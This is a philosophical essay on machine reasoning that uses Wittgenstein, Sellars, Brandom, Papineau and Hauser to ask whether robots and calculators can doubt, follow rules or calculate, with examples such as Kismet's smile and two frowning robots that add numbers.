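A similar question is whether a machine can mean what it says. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) considers C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot, whose reports reliably match what it detects and which generally does what it says it will do. If we had a real robot like this, we would act on its words as we act on other people's, and we would be much worse off if we ignored them. People rarely feel anything special when they say that the train leaves at ten, and we don't conclude that they don't mean it. This is a reply to philosophers who would object that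 a robot without sensations could never feel that it meant what it said. The essay allows that one may still decide to use "means what it says" in a way that requires feeling.

Long's point about needs does apply here. He discusses the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who accepted that machines could be rational but set demanding conditions. Rosenberg thought Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist not only didn't understand its clients but couldn't care about them. In his view, what a performance is depends partly on its purpose. Chimpanzees that have learned signs use them to talk about tickling, car rides and bananas, which matter to them. We are rightly more sceptical about Clever Hans, the horse that supposedly did arithmetic, because we have no idea what a horse would do with mathematical talents. Rosenberg concluded that an intelligent computer would have to be self-interested as well as able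 to talk, but Long doubts that anything without a life could be self-interested.

A reasoner may not need interests of its own. An accountant adds up figures for her clients' purposes, and she would be no worse at it if she found their businesses boring. Long could answer that she has her own reasons for working, such as her salary or professional pride, and that a Mars probe has none. This is a good reason to doubt that the probe wants to get its results right, but it might still be able to tell a right result from a wrong one.

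In another of Lycan's cases, a virus attacks Henrietta's nervous system, and surgeons replace her neurons one by one with tiny devices that do the same work, until none of its living tissue is left. Her intelligence, perceptions and descriptions of her experiences stay the same. Long allows that she might still count as a living organism while the rest of her body was alive. He thinks that if the surgeons replaced that too, she would be an android that voiced outdated information about a human being's feelings, and food, air and friends would no longer matter to her in the way she said they did.

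Suppose Henrietta keeps doing her household accounts throughout the operations. Someone might understandably think that at some point she stops enjoying her dinner. But Long's explanation gives us no reason to say that after one of the operations she no longer notices when she has forgotten to carry a 1. She might no longer have any use for the money, but the total would still be wrong and she would still find the mistake.

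### Proudfoot on smiling robots

Another reason to doubt robots' expressions is the context in which they occur. Proudfoot (2013), in *Can a Robot Smile?*, applies Wittgenstein's remarks about faces to Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built to interact with people. Kismet has large, childlike features, and produces a smile when someone plays with it nicely and a sad face when they take its toy away. Breazeal put words such as "happiness" in quotation marks when she described Kismet's internal states, but she and other researchers wrote that it smiled without using quotation marks, as though only the emotion were in doubt.

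Proudfoot distinguishes two senses of "smile". In the anatomical sense, anything with features arranged in the right way is smiling, including a circle with a few lines in it or a patient whose orthodontist has told him to smile into the mirror. In the embedded sense, a smile has a meaning that comes from its place in human life. Proudfoot reads Wittgenstein's remark that "a smiling mouth smiles only in a human face" as being about the embedded sense.

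One condition for a smile to be embedded is that it belongs to a normal play of expressions. Wittgenstein imagined a face with only five positions that snapped from one to the next, and asked whether its smile would be a real smile. He thought he might be unable to react to it as he does to an ordinary smile. Real expressions are varied and irregular. Kismet moves smoothly between its expressions, but Proudfoot finds that they are not varied and irregular enough to meet this condition.

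Better motors might solve that problem, but they wouldn't give the smile suitable surroundings. We can take a smile in a picture as kind if we imagine the person looking at a child at play, or as malicious if we imagine him looking at an enemy's suffering. Proudfoot says that Kismet's smile is not friendly, kind or malicious, because the robot does nothing else that would make it so. An inner feeling of happiness would not supply the missing surroundings. A face can make the movements of a smile without smiling, just as someone can move chess pieces according to the rules without playing chess. Wittgenstein imagined a man whose expressions of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, and said that this would not have the characteristic pattern of either sorrow or joy.

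Proudfoot acknowledges that the requirement seems to rule out babies too. A newborn's smile has few surroundings, and Wittgenstein said that a newborn cannot be friendly or malicious. She replies that a baby's expressions are more varied than Kismet's and occur in many more contexts, and that Wittgenstein did allow babies some primitive expressions, such as reaching for something they want. If so, an expression can have more or less of the surroundings it needs, and a robot may have enough for one expression but not for another.

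Doubting a sum depends on far less of human life than smiling maliciously does. There has to be a task with right and wrong answers and some indication that this answer may be wrong, and the doubt has to affect what happens next. Doubting a sum doesn't seem to require having friends or enemies, though it still depends on human life in that people invented addition and taught it to one another.

### Two robots that frown

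Two robots each add 34957 and 70764, announce 105621 and frown. The first then adds the columns again, finds the carry it missed, says "No, it's 105721" and withdraws its first answer. The second does nothing more, and a timer makes it frown every so often, whatever it is doing.

We cannot tell the robots apart when they frown. Their frowns are alike in the anatomical sense, and if that were enough to justify attributing the same state to both, we would have to say that both robots doubted their answers. To find out whether they do, we have to watch them for longer. Suppose each robot does twenty sums and gets four wrong. The first frowns at three of the wrong totals and one of the right ones. The second frowns at every fourth total, and one of those happens to be wrong.

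| | Frowns at the 4 wrong totals | Frowns at the 16 right totals | Share of frowns that mark a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that rechecks | 3 | 1 | 3 in 4 |
| Robot with a timer | 1 | 4 | 1 in 5 |

Both robots get one total in five wrong. When the first robot frowns, the chance that its total is wrong rises to three in four, so the frown is evidence that it has detected a mistake. When the second robot frowns, the chance stays at one in five, so the frown is evidence only about its timer.

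This does not make the frown part of the first robot's competence. If we disconnect the motors that move its brows, it will still recheck the sum and withdraw the wrong total. If we remove the rechecking and leave the frown, the robot will only be able to warn us that something may be wrong, which an amber lamp could also do. If the robot's totals count as beliefs, withdrawing one on finding the mistake is an exercise of rational competence, and the frown only accompanies it.

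A follower of Wittgenstein may object to treating the frown as a mere sign of doubt. As Proudfoot explains, Wittgenstein thought that expressing fright is part of being frightened, and perhaps frowning is part of doubting in the same way. Even so, frowning can't be essential to doubting, because the woman with the paralysed face can doubt her accounts. In a group, an expression of doubt can be part of the reasoning, as when one clerk frowns at another's figure and the other checks it. They would be less likely to find mistakes if neither could show doubt, but they could show it just as well by asking "are you sure?".

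Withdrawing an answer can also be just for show. An engineer could give the second robot another timer that makes it say "No, that's wrong" and announce a different number. We would detect this in the same way, by comparing the sums it withdrew with the ones it should have, and by checking whether the new totals were better. Even the first robot may, like Newman's chess program, be running a test that an engineer wrote, and it may have no idea why a wrong total is worth correcting. But it has responded to its mistake, which the second robot has not, and we know this from the connection between its expression, its mistake and what it did next.

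### Sparrow and Flenady on remorse and the body

Regret is harder for a machine to show than doubt. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that we can hold someone morally responsible only if we can conceive of them feeling remorse and deserving punishment. We must also be able to imagine feeling remorse ourselves for having blamed them unjustly. Following Wittgenstein, they present these as claims about how the concepts work, not as psychological findings.

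Their argument depends on how we tell whether someone feels remorse. A man who has done wrong may be sorry, or he may only be annoyed at the consequences. To find out which, we look at his face and listen to his tone of voice when he talks about what he did. They argue that if nobody could make such judgements even in principle, the distinction between remorse and irritation would have no content. Machines lack the expressive faces and bodies that would give it content. If someone told us that a filing cabinet felt remorse, we would have no idea how to find out whether it was true, and if we tried to punish the cabinet, we couldn't tell whether we had succeeded.

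Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that this is controversial, since much of the philosophical tradition denies that mental states are necessarily connected to bodies. Their main claim, about whether machines can give testimony, requires only that machines cannot be morally responsible, for whatever reason.

The argument is persuasive about filing cabinets, but its implications for a robot with a face as mobile as ours are unclear. Lycan describes an android called Harry who looks entirely lifelike and behaves in every situation as a talented adult would. Oswald Hanfling, a philosopher who wrote on Wittgenstein, imagined a similar android, Edward, who has held a steady job for years and whose colleagues respect him. If Edward wronged one of them, they could watch his face as he apologised and see whether he later avoided the subject or tried to make amends. They would distinguish remorse from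 irritation just as they do with anyone else. If this distinction is meaningful wherever people can make such judgements, it is meaningful for Edward too.

Sparrow and Flenady also write that no amount of behaviour could establish that a machine was really feeling something and not pretending. A lifelike face would not change that, so their argument needs some difference between Edward and his colleagues other than the lack of a face. The obvious candidate is that his colleagues are alive and can suffer, as Ziff and Long say. Another is what Sparrow and Flenady call moral individuality, the quality in people that makes it intelligible to owe them justice. They could say that Edward only appears to have it, but they would have to explain why without mentioning how he looks or acts.

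Hanfling thought that if Edward told his colleagues he was artificial, they would not take back everything they had said about his feelings. Long responds that they might not believe him, and that if Edward then proved it by letting them take him apart, they might well take back some of it. Both predictions are plausible, but what the colleagues would say does not settle whether they would be right about his feelings.

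A robot may withdraw a total because it has found the mistake or only because someone objected, a distinction like the one between remorse and irritation. Its face would be a poor guide to the reason. A better test is to tell it that a correct total, such as 105721, is wrong. If it checks the sum and stands by its answer, its earlier correction was probably based at least partly on the arithmetic. If it apologises and offers another number, it was probably responding to the objection. This test works on a machine without an expressive body, so the argument from the body is much weaker against rational competence than against remorse.

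### How people respond to expressive robots

People readily respond to robots' expressions. In an encounter that Proudfoot takes from Breazeal's work, a man put his face very close to that of the robot Kismet. Kismet drew back with an annoyed expression and tone of voice. The man immediately pushed his chair back about three feet and apologised.

Knowing how a robot works does not seem to prevent this. *Flesh Machines* quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle on her visit to Cog, another robot from the same group. When its designer, Rodney Brooks, called his robots "creatures", she had always mentally put the word in quotation marks. With Cog she found that the quotation marks had disappeared and that she had behaved as though another being were there, although she remained sceptical about the project. The students who had programmed Kismet themselves reported a similar effect. Prescott, in *Robots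 are not just tools*, also says there is evidence that people treat robots as more than tools even when they are obviously machines.

The encounters with Kismet and Cog are anecdotes, so they don't show how common the response is. Nor do they show whether the face caused it, since both robots also moved and looked around. The encounters also have more to do with companionship and feelings than with reasoning. The man who apologised to Kismet treated it as something he could annoy, but he may have had no opinion about whether it could reason.

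One could test for reasoning using the two frowning robots. An experimenter would show the robots' faces to only some participants, let everyone see the sums, and ask how likely each robot was to know when it had made a mistake. If people who saw the timer robot frown rated it higher than people who did not, the frown would have changed their judgement without giving them any information or making the robot more competent.

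People's readiness to attribute reasoning to a machine does not justify the attribution, because they might be just as ready if it were false. The students' response to Kismet resembles an optical illusion in this respect. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after we have measured them, but we trust the ruler over our eyes. Proudfoot argues that anyone who claims to have demonstrated artificial intelligence must rule out that observers are merely anthropomorphising an unintelligent machine.

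Hanfling would resist this, at least for feelings. He held that we don't rely on evidence when we treat others as sentient, and that contrary evidence could not refute us. That may describe how we live with other people. But it cannot be true of competence at arithmetic, because we often change our minds about whether someone has it. An employer who hires a confident bookkeeper and then finds mistakes in every ledger stops trusting his manner.

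We can often trust our immediate response to a person's face, because someone who frowns at a total has usually noticed something wrong with it, and the same brain produces both the doubt and the frown. In a robot, the expression can be entirely unconnected to the reasoning. One team may design the face and another the arithmetic, and Kismet's makers gave it childlike features so that people would treat it like an infant. How far we can trust a robot's frown therefore depends on how its makers connected the face to the rest of the machine, which we can find out only by inspecting the machine or by checking its frowns against its mistakes.

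## Conforming to a rule and following it

A robot that rechecks its sums can find a missing carry without knowing that there is a rule for addition. It conforms to the rule. A pupil who rechecks her sums seems also to follow it, because she knows what the rule requires and acts on that knowledge. Philosophers since Kant have tried to explain this difference.

### Kant on laws and the conception of laws

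Kant wrote in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their conception of laws. A planet moves as the law of gravitation describes but has no conception of gravity. A woman who has promised to return a friend's book on Friday takes it back because she thinks people should keep their promises. If she had forgotten her promise and happened to leave the book at her friend's house that day, she would have conformed to the principle without following it. She could also have broken her promise and kept the book. Kant distinguished laws by which everything does happen from laws by which everything ought to happen but often does not.

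Stout, in *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*, shows that a word like "ought" doesn't distinguish rules that are followed from rules that are only conformed to. A cook may say that the soufflé should collapse if you open the oven door at the wrong time, but the cook isn't telling the soufflé what to do. Stout looks instead at how a rule is related to the thing it covers. Iron rusts in moist air, so it is sensitive to moisture, but it is not sensitive to the rule that iron rusts in moist air. It would rust just the same if the science books stated the opposite rule. A rational agent behaves differently when the rules change, so the woman can stay at home on Friday if her friend tells her to keep the book.

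Seeing whether a machine's behavior changes when a rule changes doesn't show whether the machine is following the rule. If everyone agreed to use the plus sign for multiplication, a pocket calculator would go on adding, while a language model told that "+" now means "times" will usually answer 3 + 4 with 12. But a thermostat also behaves differently when someone turns its dial, and the dial's position is only a physical condition. The model may be responding to the instruction as a rule, or only in the way the thermostat responds to its dial.

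The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), takes Kant to mean that our own acknowledgement of a rule comes between the rule and what we do. Stout objects that this replaces one puzzling relation with two. We now have to explain how the woman gets from the rule to acknowledging it, and from acknowledging it to walking to her friend's house. If the second step is mere cause and effect, the walk is no more rational than rusting. If the second step is rational too, we still haven't explained what makes it so by appealing to the acknowledgement. Stout suggests that a rational agent is subject to a second-order rule that whatever the other rules prescribe should happen. Respect for the rules is then a consequence of behaving this way, not a separate cause of it. If he is right, we don't need to find an inner act of acknowledgement in a machine before saying that it follows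 rules.

### Sellars on learning a language

If following a rule means acting on a conception of it, it is hard to see how anyone could learn a first language. Wilfrid Sellars raised this problem in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*). Suppose learning English means learning to obey its rules, and one of them is to call only red things "red". To obey this rule, a child has to understand it, so she must already have a language for talking about red things and about words. If she has to learn that language by obeying its rules, she needs another one first, and so on without end.

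Saying that the child only picks up habits, as a parrot does, would avoid the problem, but it would also mean that the rules of English have nothing to do with why she speaks as she does. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) describes a middle case he calls pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to produce it and weakened the tendency to depart from it. The creature need not intend the pattern. Natural selection has done this for the "language" of bees, and parents do it deliberately for their children.

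The parents start from a rule about how things ought to be, for example that their daughter ought to say "red" when she sees something red and not when she sees a lemon. They infer from it what they ought to do, such as smiling when she gets it right and correcting her when she doesn't. The parents follow rules, and as a result the child conforms to them. The rule is therefore part of the explanation of what she says, although she hasn't grasped it. Jefferson's dog, which learned to keep its muddy paws off the chairs, conforms to a rule in much the same way.

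According to Sellars, perceiving and inferring remain pattern-governed in adults. We can decide to look into the next room, but we can't decide to take there to be a burglar in it. In his example of inference, Jones thinks that all men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men. Smith thinks that he is entitled to say "All men are mortal", that this entitles him to say "No non-mortals are men", and that he may therefore say it. Only Jones infers that no non-mortals are men, since Smith concludes only that he may say so. If every inference had to go through a thought about entitlement, Smith would need another such thought to reach his own conclusion, and another for that one, so he would never reach it. Jones's inference is still correct, even though he didn't decide to make it. Sellars compares this with sorrow for someone bereaved, which can also be right without being an action.

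Children learn to do more than conform to rules. They learn to talk about what people say, to criticise it, and to criticise themselves, and eventually they can propose new standards. According to Sellars, they learn to talk about things and about words at the same time, tentatively, rather than in neat stages with things first.

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars explains meaning by the rule-governed moves speakers make but does not clearly explain what these moves are. This makes Sellars's account especially hard to apply to machines, because we need to know what counts as a move before we can say whether a machine has made one.

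### Trained machines as pattern-governed

Engineers build a pocket calculator rather than train it, so its behavior isn't pattern-governed in Sellars's sense. But the engineers reason rather like the parents in his account, starting from what the calculator ought to display and working out what they ought to build.

Training can make a language model conform to a rule whether or not the model has grasped it. When developers train a model on people's ratings, the raters usually have guidelines about what makes a good reply, and training strengthens the model's tendency to produce such replies. When developers have a computer check the model's solutions to mathematical problems, they do so because they think the answers ought to be right. In both cases, people follow a rule about the model's output, and the model comes to conform to it.

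The earlier and much longer stage of training, on ordinary text, fits less well. It reinforces spelling mistakes and wrong sums along with everything else, and nobody has judged that the text ought to continue that way. The rules influence this stage only because most people who wrote the text were trying to spell and add correctly.

Sellars thought any language needs three kinds of pattern. Speakers respond to what they perceive, as when they say "This is red". They validly infer one sentence from another. They also act on what they say, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. A model that handles only text has little besides inference. Many current models can also take in photographs and operate other software, so they have at least rough counterparts of all three.

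It seems fair, then, to put language models in Sellars's middle category, along with small children. It is harder to say whether they can leave it as children do. They already write criticisms of other people's reasoning and of their own. Sellars couldn't dismiss these criticisms just because they are a product of training, since he thought children also learn the language of criticism that way. He would need to show that a child's criticisms are connected with the rest of the child's behaviour in some way that a model's are not.

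### Brandom's arguments about explicit rules and regularities

Brandom asks Sellars's question about norms in general. He argues against two simple answers: that norms are always explicit rules, and that they are only regularities in what people do.

Brandom's argument against explicit rules uses an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and after 1000 the pupil writes 1004 and 1008. The teacher says that she should have gone on in the same way. The pupil answers that she did, because she understood the instruction to mean adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil can misapply that explanation too. If applying a rule correctly always required another rule, nobody could ever apply one correctly. Brandom concludes that some performances must be correct without an explicit rule that makes them correct.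 He criticises Kant for relying on explicit rules, but Kiesselbach (2012) points out in *Constructing Commitment* that Brandom admits in a footnote that Kant had warned of this regress.

A computer's circuits carry out the program without interpreting it, so the regress of interpretations ends there. But physical causes don't make one circuit right and another wrong. The circuit with the cut wire also did what physical causes made it do, and it gave two as the sum of three and one. We still need a standard, and we might hope to find it in what the machine, or the person, regularly does.

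Brandom's second argument is that there is no such thing as *the* regularity in a stretch of behaviour. Suppose someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8. All the rules below fit what she has written, with *n* standing for a number's place in the series:

| Rule | Fifth number | Sixth number |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 each time | 10 | 12 |
| Write 2, 4, 6, 8 over and over | 2 | 4 |
| Write only the last digit of each even number | 0 | 2 |
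| 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) | 34 | 132 |

In the last rule, one of the brackets is zero in each of the first four places, so only 2*n* is left. In the fifth place the brackets come to 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, so the number is 34. If we first multiply the brackets by one eighth, they add only 3 and the fifth number is 13. With a suitable multiplier, we can get any fifth number we like. Waiting to see her fifth number doesn't help either, because if she writes 10, we can multiply by another bracket, (*n* − 5), to get a rule that fits all five numbers and departs from "add 2" at the sixth.

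Besides not knowing which rule she has in mind, we face the problem that whatever she writes will fit some rule. If she writes 13, for example, she breaks the rule "add 2" but conforms to the rule with one eighth in it. So if the norm were only a regularity in her behaviour, she could never make a mistake.

One could also consider a pupil's dispositions, meaning what she would write in cases she never reaches. Brandom replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A tired pupil may be disposed to drop a carry in every long sum, but that doesn't make it right to drop it. Saul Kripke made a similar point about machines, which can break down. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, thinks Brandom dismisses dispositions too quickly. A defender of dispositions could count only those the pupil has when she is rested and attentive, but would have to say what else good conditions include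 without defining them as the ones in which she gets the sum right.

### Norms in what people treat as correct

Brandom concludes that norms are implicit in practices. Before anybody states a rule, people already treat some performances as correct and others as incorrect, and this treatment makes them so. As Hattiangadi reconstructs the account, someone is committed or entitled to something because others take her to be, which at first means that they are disposed to punish her in some circumstances and not in others. In the crudest communities, they beat offenders with sticks or keep them away from gatherings. Later, the punishment may itself change what someone is entitled to do. For example, a pupil who keeps writing 1004 after 1000 gets red crosses, and eventually others stop letting her keep score.

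Hattiangadi objects that if we use punishment to explain what makes an answer correct, the original problem returns, because we then have to explain what makes the punishment correct. John points at something and tells Emma that it is red, and Emma later punishes him. Her punishments so far, like his remarks, are finite in number and fit many rules, so they don't settle what she is punishing him for. A teacher who has ticked 2, 4, 6 and 8 and crossed out 9 may be punishing departures from "add 2", or she may just be punishing odd numbers. If we say that she has the rule "add 2" in mind, we are back with explicit rules and the regress. If she has only a disposition to cross things out, it will include her own mistakes, since teachers sometimes cross out right answers, so it can't settle which of her crosses are correct.

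Kiesselbach explains that, in Brandom's considered view, norms depend on how people *ought* to treat performances and not just on how they do. Anyone who describes a community's norms already takes part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, and so cannot describe those norms from outside any such practice. This view avoids Hattiangadi's objection but looks circular. The philosopher Gideon Rosen compared it to the statement that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correctly attributed to Vermeer, which is true but doesn't help anyone tell whether a painting is authentic.

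Kiesselbach tries to show that the circle is harmless. On this view, people's reactions affect one another. A teacher crosses out an answer, the pupil protests, a colleague takes a look, and in the end they agree. A philosopher who says that the cross was right is adding another reaction to this process, not reporting on it from outside. People use words such as "correct" to bring their responses into line with one another. This is a plausible account of what the words are for, but it is less convincing about sums. A whole school could come to agree on dropping every carry when adding. Kiesselbach can reply that our disagreement with the school would make us part of the process, but it seems that the school's answers would be wrong even if no outsider ever heard of them.

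Thompson, in *Normative Binding*, defends Brandom on this ground, taking mathematics as the hard case. Geometers who follow Euclid hold one another to the claim that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but geometers who study curved surfaces do not. On a globe, for example, the equator and the lines of longitude through Dublin and Winnipeg form a triangle with three right angles. Thompson concludes that the community sets the norms. But geometers can only choose which surfaces to study and what to mean by "straight". Once they have chosen, they can't decide what the angles add up to. Likewise, people might have used the plus sign for something else, but given how they do use it, nobody could have made 105621 the right answer to Turing's sum. A community's practice may well explain which rule its members are following, but it is much harder to see how it could explain what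 the rule requires in a new case.

If Brandom is right about even the first of these, we can't tell whether a machine is bound by a norm by looking only inside it. We also have to look at how others treat it and whether it treats them as right or wrong in turn. Users mark a chatbot's answers as good or bad, and developers use some of these marks to change the model. But being corrected is not enough for the chatbot to be bound by a norm, since a gardener also cuts back a rose that grows the wrong way, and the rose hasn't broken any rule.

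### The view that thought does not follow rules

All these accounts assume that rules govern thinking and speaking. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that rules govern speaking, and *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game* (Child 2024) sets out their case in order to answer it. Glüer and Wikforss accept that a word can be applied correctly or incorrectly, given what it means, but they think this is only analogous to keeping or breaking a rule. On their view, someone who follows a rule treats it as a reason for what she does. Yet when we ask people why they apply a familiar word as they do, they soon run out of reasons, and Wittgenstein himself wrote that he followed rules "blindly". Glüer and Wikforss argue that if people have no reasons at this basic level, nothing distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to it.

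Child replies by imagining someone questioning him as he writes 1002 after 1000. He writes it because the rule "add 2" requires it, and he thinks the rule requires it because this is the same step as going from 2 to 4. Asked why it is the same step, he can only say that it just is. He has no further reason for thinking that the rule requires 1002, but he still has his reason for writing it. A parrot or a machine that produced the same series would have no such reason. It would have no idea that 1004 was wrong, or that there were any rules.

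A person can follow a rule without being able to state it. Child once read "Cometh the hour, cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew at once that it was wrong, but he worked out only later that "cometh" is singular. Likewise, chess players who couldn't recite the rules can tell an opponent that a bishop doesn't move like that.

The reply shows that people can have a rule as their reason even though their reasons run out. It does not explain what it is to have a rule as one's reason, and Child doesn't think anyone could explain this without circularity. That makes his account hard to apply to anything more complex than a parrot. A language model that continues the series with 1002 can also write that 1004 would be wrong because the rule is to add 2, and it can object to an illegal move with a bishop. It may still be only producing the words, but Child's contrast with the parrot doesn't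 give us a way to find out.

David Papineau goes further than Glüer and Wikforss and denies that there are any special norms of thought. In his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), he treats truth as a plain descriptive property, like the speed of a car. If you want true beliefs, you ought to use methods that reliably produce them, which he thinks include deductive logic, just as you ought to tune your car well if you want it to go fast. Sometimes the "ought" is moral, because it matters morally that people have true beliefs about, say, the dangers of smoking. But if truth has neither personal nor moral value in some case, nothing makes it true that you ought to reason well.

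Papineau describes an elderly man who avoids all evidence about his risk of cancer because it would upset him. He also describes a youth who has heard that people with an inflated opinion of themselves are happier and more successful, and so looks for evidence that will flatter him. Papineau thinks both are behaving sensibly and breaking no norm.

But these two only control what evidence they come across. Papineau himself doubts that people can deliberately reject a conclusion supported by evidence they already have. Suppose the elderly man does open a letter from his doctor, understands that his risk is high, and concludes that it is low. He has now reasoned badly, even though he never wanted the truth and is happier without it. Papineau could say that the man's belief is merely false and badly supported, and that we call this a failing because we usually care about truth. That position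 is consistent, but the examples give us no reason to adopt it.

A better argument for his view is that infants and many animals seem to have beliefs although they follow no norms of judgement. Sellars's middle category can accommodate infants, whose parents follow the norms on their behalf, but a fox has no one to do this for it. If the fox believes that a rabbit is in the hedge, then having beliefs can't depend on grasping norms or on having teachers who do. This leaves open whether further norms apply to creatures that can grasp them.

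### What would remain of the contrast with machines

If Glüer and Wikforss are right, we can no longer say that people follow rules whenever they speak, while machines only conform to them. But people would still follow some rules. Child uses Wittgenstein's comparison with a judge, who uses the statute book to decide a thief's sentence, not as a record of how the nation deals with thieves. A pupil can use the instruction to carry the 1 in the same way, whether or not she also follows rules when she uses the word "red". A calculator carries the 1 without using any such instruction.

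If Papineau is right, people differ from machines partly in what they value. An accountant ought to add correctly because she wants the right total, or because her clients will suffer if she gets it wrong. A calculator wants nothing, and only the people who use or repair it ought to do anything about its mistakes. Being made to add correctly wouldn't mean that it ought to, since Papineau rejects this kind of inference. Evolution may have designed our knuckles for hitting people, he says, but it doesn't follow that we ought to hit anyone. Whether a language model ought to reason well would depend on whether it wants anything, or whether moral reasons apply to it.

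People can also aim at truth deliberately. Psychologists have found that we reason badly much of the time, yet people have sent a man to the moon. Papineau's explanation is that we normally rely on quick, unreliable methods but can deliberately use better ones when it matters. To do this, we need the idea of a true belief, which he thinks infants and probably all animals lack. This requirement would not separate people from machines, because infants would fail it, as the calculator does, and a machine would meet it if it could tell which of its methods led to true beliefs and chose them for that reason.

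## Whether a calculator calculates

People say without hesitation that pocket calculators add and multiply, and adding and multiplying seem to be clear cases of thinking. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, turned these two commonplaces into an argument about his own calculator, which he named Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

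Hauser supposed that most people would reject the conclusion that pocket calculators think, but their resistance may be weaker than he thought. In *Empirical Investigations*, Livengood and Sytsma asked native English speakers whether a machine could think, and 17 of 65 said yes. When they asked other people about a computer, 27 of 75 said yes, and about a robot, 27 of 56, although almost everyone agreed that computers and robots are machines. The samples were small and nobody was asked about pocket calculators, but intuitions that change with the word used in the question are a weak reason to reject a valid argument.

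The argument is valid if "calculate" means the same in both premises. Anyone who accepts that calculating is thinking but rejects the conclusion has to show that Cal doesn't calculate in the sense that a pupil does. If Cal does calculate in that sense, a calculator that shows a wrong total has made an arithmetical mistake, as well as failing to do what its owner needed.

### Consciousness, autonomy and meaning

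Hauser rejects any proposed difference between Cal and a person if it would mean that people don't calculate either, or that we can't tell whether they do.

One proposal is that nothing really calculates unless it is conscious of doing so. Hauser replies that if we relied on consciousness to decide who calculates, we should doubt whether anyone else does, because we can't observe their consciousness. We have no such doubts, so we must be relying on something else. This is a good point about how we recognise calculating, but what calculating consists in may be a different matter. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before they knew about the atoms that make it gold. Consciousness could likewise be essential to calculating even if we don't use it to recognise calculating. Hauser's opponents would still have to give a reason for thinking it is essential, and a cashier can add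 up a bill while thinking about lunch, which suggests that it isn't.

Another proposal is that machines can only do what we tell them. Hauser asks how we know that people are any freer. If each of us knows it from an inner sense of freedom, we can't know it about anyone else, and without that sense we would hardly know it about ourselves. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) prints Hauser's exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, who commented on the argument in 1991. Rapaport notes that calculators can do things nobody deliberately programmed. On many models, a user can raise a number to a power by pressing the multiplication key once and the equals key repeatedly, and the manual often doesn't mention it. Freedom also seems to have little to do with adding, since a clerk who adds up columns under strict orders is still adding.

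Hauser takes more seriously the objection that a calculator's symbols mean something to us but nothing to the calculator. He thinks the philosopher John Searle's version is just the demand for consciousness again, because Searle doesn't name a difference that other people could observe. Fred Dretske did name one, arguing that a person's word "dog" means dogs because seeing and hearing dogs has led her to use it, while a computer's stored symbol for dogs has no such connection. Hauser objects that someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and that if Dretske were right, most of the words in Helen Keller's books would have meant little or nothing to her.

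Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, since nobody has ever seen or heard one. Perhaps one must be able to count pairs of things to mean two by "2". But a person cut off from all her senses could still count her breaths, or the carries in a sum. Hauser thinks a calculator has enough contact with the world if it can count key presses.

Rapaport answers that a pocket calculator can't count its key presses. In his view, it is enough that its wiring links the numerals on the keys and the display to internal states. But the makers supplied part of that link when they printed the keys. If they had swapped the labels on the 5 and 6 keys, the circuits would work as before, and a user who typed 5 + 1 would get 7, which would be wrong only by the standards of someone who reads the keys.

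A calculator also lacks most of the abilities that people have. Hauser imagines programming his laptop to do sums by exactly Cal's procedure, and finds it odd to say that the laptop calculates and Cal doesn't, just because the laptop can do other things. Rapaport agrees that Cal calculates, but he distinguishes a minimal sense of "thinking", which requires at least one mental ability, from a maximal sense, which requires all or most of them. He finds the argument sound but unexciting if "thinking" is meant in the minimal sense. Hauser replies that Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense.

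Rapaport also asks how little a thing could do and still think in the minimal sense. A machine might add only 2 and 3, and a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other shows the same answer when someone turns it over. He is inclined to draw the line between devices that run programs and things that just have writing on them, but finds it hard to say exactly where it falls.

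Hauser's main positive argument that Cal calculates is that a person could follow Cal's procedure, and would be calculating if she did. But she would be following it as a rule, and his critics dispute whether Cal does that too or only conforms to it.

### Wittgenstein's accidental machine

Wittgenstein asked in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* whether a calculating machine calculates. In a passage that Raleigh discusses in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, he imagines that one has come into existence by accident. Someone presses its knobs without meaning to, or an animal walks over it, and it gives the product of 25 and 20.

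By Hauser's standard this machine calculates, since it goes through the same procedure as one from a factory. Wittgenstein thought something was missing, because it is essential to mathematics, he wrote, that people also use its signs "in mufti" (in plain clothes), meaning outside mathematics. A tiler laying 25 rows of 20 tiles multiplies, orders 500 and expects them to cover the floor. If they don't, he recounts the rows or checks his multiplication. When the animal walks over the machine, nobody has asked a question, and the 500 is not a count of tiles or of anything else.

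A human being can lack the same thing. Wittgenstein also imagined a person who was trained to read through proofs, nodding after every correct step and shaking his head at a mistake, but was otherwise incapable of thought. So he was not simply contrasting people with machines.

Hauser's calculator does have a place in people's lives, and its owner may well use it when buying tiles. But one could say that it is the owner who calculates, using the calculator as he might use an abacus. Rapaport rejects this view because he holds that anything that executes an algorithm for arithmetic calculates. By that principle the accidental machine calculates too, so Wittgenstein's example is a reason to doubt the principle.

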